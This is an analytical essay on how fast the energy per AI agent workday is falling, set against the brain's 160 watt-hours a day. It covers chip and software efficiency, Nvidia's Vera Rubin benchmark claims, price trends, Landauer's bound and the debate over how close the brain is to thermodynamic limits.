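The energy needed for work that AI can already do is probably falling four- to eightfold a year. For the hardest work that companies give to agents, it may not be falling at all, because new models tend to be larger and use more tokens. One estimate puts the physical limit for conventional chips at about 200 times the efficiency of those on sale in 2023. At that limit, even an AI workday now estimated at 20 kilowatt-hours would take less energy than the brain's 160 watt-hours.

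Three quantities determine the energy:

energy per workday = tokens per workday × operations per token / useful operations per joule

The tokens here are those the model must process afresh, since a cached token takes little arithmetic. Each takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Useful operations per joule accounts for all the energy the data center draws, so it falls when chips wait for memory.

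The rough estimate of 30 watt-hours (108,000 joules) for a workday of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 gives a sense of the sizes. It assumed 12 million tokens. If 96% of them came from the cache, as in Hausfather's logs, the model would have to process 480,000. It uses 49 billion weights for any one token, according to Quilici and colleagues, so each token takes about 98 billion operations:

480,000 × 98 billion = 4.7 × 10^16 operations

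4.7 × 10^16 / 108,000 = 0.44 trillion useful operations per joule

At its advertised peak, the same chip does about 11 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, 25 times as many. Energy used by the rest of the building accounts for a factor of 2.5. Most of the remaining factor of ten probably comes from time the chip spends reading memory or waiting, and from attention, which this count leaves out. Better use of existing chips could therefore save as much energy as several years of chip improvements.

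### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. The most efficient chips at the time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Nvidia's H100, at up to 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year on its energy page.

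The efficiency of a company's whole stock of chips improves a little more slowly than that of new chips, because the stock includes old ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its electrical capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power per watt therefore rose by about 34% a year.

These trends understate AI's gains, because models also moved to shorter numbers. Rubin's advertised 22 trillion 4-bit operations per joule is 16 times the H100's 16-bit figure. The chips came out four years apart, so operations per joule doubled every year on average. Developers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because only 4 of the original 16 bits are left. SemiAnalysis notes that Rubin already has an arithmetic unit for 3-bit numbers.

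Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip can run agents, which need fast chip-to-chip links and enough memory for long contexts. Epoch AI therefore built an index that includes both, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

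Li's comparison doesn't include electricity, but the 40% trend allows a rough conversion. If computing per watt rose 1.4-fold, 2.6 times the computing would have taken about 1.9 times the power. Capacity for agents per watt would then have risen about 2.5-fold in a year. I prefer this figure for hardware only when metered data isn't available, because it combines chip specifications with a long-run average.

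Software improvements also reduce the energy per AI worker, without new chips. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that developers tested against the AgentX benchmark. Many help a system find an agent's earlier context in memory instead of computing it again. Eight B300 chips serving 384 agents found 91% of the context in their fastest memory. Eight B200s serving 196 agents found only 73% there and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

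### Vera Rubin and the thirtyfold claim

In August 2026, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported that, in the company's own measurements, its Vera Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on recorded coding sessions. According to Nvidia's technical post, the figure is for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at one speed, 160 tokens a second for each user.

The speed matters because every system produces fewer tokens in total as it serves each user faster. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A newer system can usually keep its batches large at speeds where the older one can serve little more than one user at a time, so the ratio between them depends on the speed at which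 they are compared. The figures in this table are invented.

| Speed per user | Old system's output per megawatt | New system's output per megawatt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 100 tokens/s | 30 | 210 | 7 |
| 160 tokens/s | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| 200 tokens/s | 0 | 100 | none |

This new system would be only three times better for a customer whose agents run at 30 tokens a second, although a seller could truthfully advertise it as "up to 30 times" better.

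Other tests of Vera Rubin show smaller gains. In the November MLPerf results for Kimi K3, with a minimum of 50 tokens a second, Nvidia reports 41,414 tokens a second on about 101 kilowatts, or 2.4 joules per token. The GB300 system used 27 joules per token, 11 times as much. Across three models, Nvidia puts the gain at 5 to 10 times. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, ran DeepSeek R1 on both generations and got 10 times as many tokens per megawatt from Vera Rubin.

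Part of even the elevenfold gain comes from running the older system inefficiently, with one session per chip while Rubin ran 32. The power figures, however, may understate the gain. They come to 3.2 kilowatts per Rubin chip, well above its 2.3-kilowatt rating, but only 1.25 kilowatts per GB300 chip, which is below its rating. The Rubin figure may include supporting equipment that the GB300 figure leaves out.

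No outside test seems to have confirmed the thirtyfold claim. SemiAnalysis, which designed the benchmark, launched it in August without any Rubin results, and Nvidia described its own numbers as pending SemiAnalysis's review. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not Rubin's. SemiAnalysis also said it had not checked CoreWeave's early figures. A gain of about tenfold at moderately high speeds is plausible, since two companies found it with different models, but both have a commercial interest in the result.

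The gain is probably smaller for agents that run slowly. At 20 to 30 tokens a second, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro already has nearly all the efficiency that batching can provide, and Rubin's advertised arithmetic per joule is only about twice the GB300's. If the true gain at that speed is a factor of 2 to 10, chip power per agent would fall from 16 watts to between 1.6 and 8 watts.

Very fast agents will be harder to improve. According to SemiAnalysis, each generation of GPUs reads memory two to three times as fast as the last, but the delay before a read begins hasn't shortened. If memory speed were the only limit, eight B200s could generate about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user of the GLM-5 model. The fastest conventional setup in SemiAnalysis's data, a GB300 rack, reached 181. A program called TileRT reached 340 on eight B200s by keeping the whole model running as one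 continuous process, but it could serve only one user at a time.

### What better models save

Google has published the clearest record of falling energy use in a real service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues estimated that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, and the 160 watt-hours it uses in an eight-hour working day would power about 670 such prompts.

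| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |

The study left out training, the internet connection and the user's phone or computer. The median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, according to the study. Google attributed a factor of 23 to changes in its models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping its machines busier.

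A 33-fold yearly fall is unlikely to be typical. The median describes an ordinary short question, so it would barely change if a minority of users started sending enormous ones. People may also have asked different questions in 2025 than in 2024, and the study didn't hold the questions or answer quality fixed. It shows how much energy a company can save on simple requests by redesigning its models for efficiency, but it doesn't cover agents that work for hours.

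Research on algorithmic efficiency holds capability fixed, but most of it concerns training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The saving is smaller when running a model than when training it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If developers shrink both by the same factor, a sixfold saving in training compute makes the model √6, or about 2.4, times smaller, and each token it produces takes about 2.4 times fewer operations. Developers can save more when running the model by training a smaller one on more tokens than would minimize training compute. Some of the saving can be lost if the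 smaller model needs longer reasoning to reach the same answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied use directly by tracking the cost of running benchmarks over time. The price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which reduces the influence of changes in competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

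Together, the threefold gain from models and the 1.4-fold gain from chips cut the energy per AI worker 4.2-fold a year. Replacing the chip gain with the 2.5-fold hardware gain for agents raises the total to 7.5-fold. The higher figure may count some gains twice, because part of the threefold model gain could come from newer chips having more memory for the same amount of arithmetic.

### Why prices fall faster than energy

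The price of a given level of AI performance has probably fallen faster than the energy it requires. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with declines of 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

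Energy almost certainly fell more slowly than price, because part of the fall in price came from cheaper chips. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in price by 1.49 leaves an 8.7-fold fall from changes in models, serving and profit margins. If all of that came from needing fewer operations, and chips did 1.4 times as many operations per joule each year, energy would have fallen 12-fold a year.

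But some of the price drop must have come from shrinking margins, which save no electricity. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Prices can also fall because investors cover a company's losses, as a reader noted in a comment on the article. The 4.7-fold rate for older capabilities, where less of the premium remains, is within the energy estimate of 4.2- to 7.5-fold.

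Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gathered 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, they fell about 52% a year, or twofold. That estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by two-thirds. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, including many models that are poor value.

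### Why the hardest work may not take less energy

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens and the number of tokens grew faster than the price per token fell. Price per task is the most relevant price measure for an AI worker, since an employer wants finished tasks. It doesn't measure energy directly, but if it stays level and the electricity used per dollar changes little, the energy per task also changes little.

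Agents have increased token use further. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, showing that the average prompt had grown about fourfold. In that data, an agent's request used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Some agents also start other agents, each with its own context. Caching limits the effect on energy, but each chip can still serve fewer sessions at once when contexts are longer.

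Models have also grown. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.6, which is one reason Kimi K3's sessions needed much more power on the GB300 than DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

| Factor | For work AI could already do a year ago | For the hardest work AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday | Roughly level, or falling | Rising with reasoning, context and task length |
| Operations per token | Falling about 2- to 3-fold a year | Rising when developers release larger models |
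| Useful operations per joule | Rising 1.4- to 2.5-fold a year | Rising, but less where agents have to run fast |

Suppose a new agent uses three times as many tokens as its predecessor, needs 2.8 times as many operations per token, and runs on hardware that is 2.5 times as efficient. Its energy use per workday is then 3.4 times as high. These multipliers are only an example, but none of them is unusual for the past year.

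Higher success rates, by contrast, reduce the energy per accepted result. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026. If each attempt took the same energy, the energy per accepted result halved. For a job that every earlier agent failed, the energy per result is undefined until an agent succeeds, after which it is finite but may be very large.

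A given job therefore probably takes the most energy when AI can first do it, and less each year afterward. An employer's energy use per agent will fall quickly if the agent stays on the same work, but may not fall at all if the employer always moves to the newest model and gives it harder work. Total energy use can grow much faster than energy use per agent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month.

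### When would an AI workday reach 160 watt-hours?

If energy per workday falls by the same factor r every year, the time it takes to reach the brain's 160 watt-hours is

years = ln(starting energy / 160 Wh) / ln(r)

The EA Forum model's 20 kilowatt-hours is 125 times what the brain uses. If the model's figure fell threefold each year, it would match the brain's in about 4.4 years. If it fell tenfold each year, that would take about 2.1 years.

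| Starting energy per workday | 1.4-fold a year (chips alone) | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kWh | 14.3 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 kWh | 10.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 kWh | 5.4 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that energy falls at a constant rate, but prices, at least, fall more slowly as a capability gets older. The starting point matters as much as the rate, and 20 kilowatt-hours is probably too high. If the estimate of 30 to 90 watt-hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 is right, some AI workers already use less energy than the brain.

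The table also holds the work fixed. In 4.4 years, an agent might do today's analyst work on 160 watt-hours, but by then employers may have moved their analysts' work to more demanding tasks, which would use most of their electricity.

### Landauer's bound and the limits of conventional chips

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into one, so the bit loses some of its disorder, or entropy. The second law of thermodynamics requires that entropy to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that each erased bit must release at least

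E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Rubin at its advertised peak uses about 4.6 × 10^-14 joules per 4-bit operation, 16 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the actual gap is smaller, but even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, Rubin would use 16,000 times the minimum energy. Landauer's bound therefore doesn't prevent AI workers from using far less energy than a brain.

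It isn't an absolute limit on computing either, because a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. It would run its steps backward to clean up its intermediate results. Engineers call this reversible computing. Such a machine has to run slowly to save energy, and it needs extra parts to hold the results until it can undo them. No reversible machine comes close to running a large language model.

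Conventional chips will reach other limits long before Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of chips made with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. They added up the energy a processor loses by switching its transistors, charging the wires between them, and leaking current through transistors that are off. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

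Rubin's advertised peak is about 1/210 of that limit. The H100 had no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so any comparison with the limit had to convert from its performance on longer numbers. The 1/210 figure is therefore not evidence that chips have failed to improve since 2023. At an improvement of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

Dividing the estimates of an AI workday by 200 shows what such chips would mean if nothing else changed.

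| Energy per workday now | At 200 times the efficiency | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kWh | 100 Wh | 0.6 |
| 6 kWh | 30 Wh | 0.2 |
| 1 kWh | 5 Wh | 0.03 |
| 30 Wh | 0.15 Wh | 0.001 |

All four would fall below the brain's energy use even if the models didn't improve. But the estimate covers only the processor. For the whole workday to take 200 times less energy, external memory, networking and cooling would have to improve as much. If they didn't improve at all, they would soon account for nearly all of the energy used.

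### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in a LessWrong essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency a conventional computer could reach doing the same computation. He later used this conclusion to dispute predictions that AI on the same hardware would suddenly become vastly more capable than people.

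By Olin-Ammentorp's numbers, the brain uses between 3 × 10^-14 and 3 × 10^-13 joules for each synaptic event, 10 million to 100 million times Landauer's bound. Cannell argues that the bound is the wrong standard because it applies to erasing a bit very slowly and with no margin against errors from random heat. A switch that has to work quickly and reliably needs tens of times as much energy, or about 10^-19 joules.

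He adds two further energy requirements. A synapse weights a signal by a strength that can take many values, and a digital circuit needs many switching steps to do the same. Sending the result also takes energy, in proportion to the distance. Wiring accounts for much of the energy used in brains and chips alike, so a computer with as many connections as a brain couldn't avoid that energy use.

At 10^-19 joules a step, the energy of one synaptic event is enough for 300,000 to 3 million steps. Cannell's case depends on each event and its share of the wiring needing at least a tenth of that, or 30,000 to 300,000 steps, because only then is the brain within a factor of ten of the limit.

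Critics have most directly attacked Cannell's figure for the energy lost in wiring. DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), disputes that a signal must lose a fixed minimum of energy for every nanometer it travels. Electrical cables and optical fibers carry bits over long distances with far smaller losses. Cannell's figure describes the tiny, lossy wires that fit inside a chip or a brain. It may be a fair guide to what engineers can build at that density, but that would make it a practical limit rather than a physical one.

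The number of steps per event is also open to doubt. A synapse releases transmitter only about 20% of the time, so it's hard to believe that each event amounts to precise arithmetic. A computer might need only a few low-precision operations to get the same useful result. Cannell would have to reply that the randomness is itself useful to the brain's computation or averages out over many synapses.

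The biology supports a narrower version of his claim. Mammalian neurons let in only about 24% more sodium than a spike requires, so evolution seems to have removed most of the waste from that step. This is evidence that the brain is close to the best that cells signaling with sodium can do, but that limit doesn't apply to transistors, which don't pump sodium.

Cannell's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that conventional chips can reach at most 4,700 trillion operations per joule. That is 130 to 1,300 times the brain's 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. If one 4-bit operation can replace one event, conventional chips could eventually do the brain's computation on a small fraction of its energy. But at the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain does the equivalent of 5,000 trillion operations per joule, which the best possible chip would only about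 match. The disagreement depends on how much arithmetic it takes to replace a synaptic event, which neuroscientists can't yet say.

If Cannell is right, an AI that reproduced everything a brain computes would need at least about 2 watts. A megawatt could then run at most 500,000 of them, compared with 50,000 at the brain's 20 watts. It could run many more if his critics are right.

Neither position limits an AI worker that does a job with less computation than a brain. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 2.9 × 10^19 operations in an eight-hour day. The DeepSeek agent's workday took about 4.7 × 10^16, or roughly 1/600 as many. If its work is good enough to accept, such an agent can use less energy than a brain even on chips that do fewer operations per joule.
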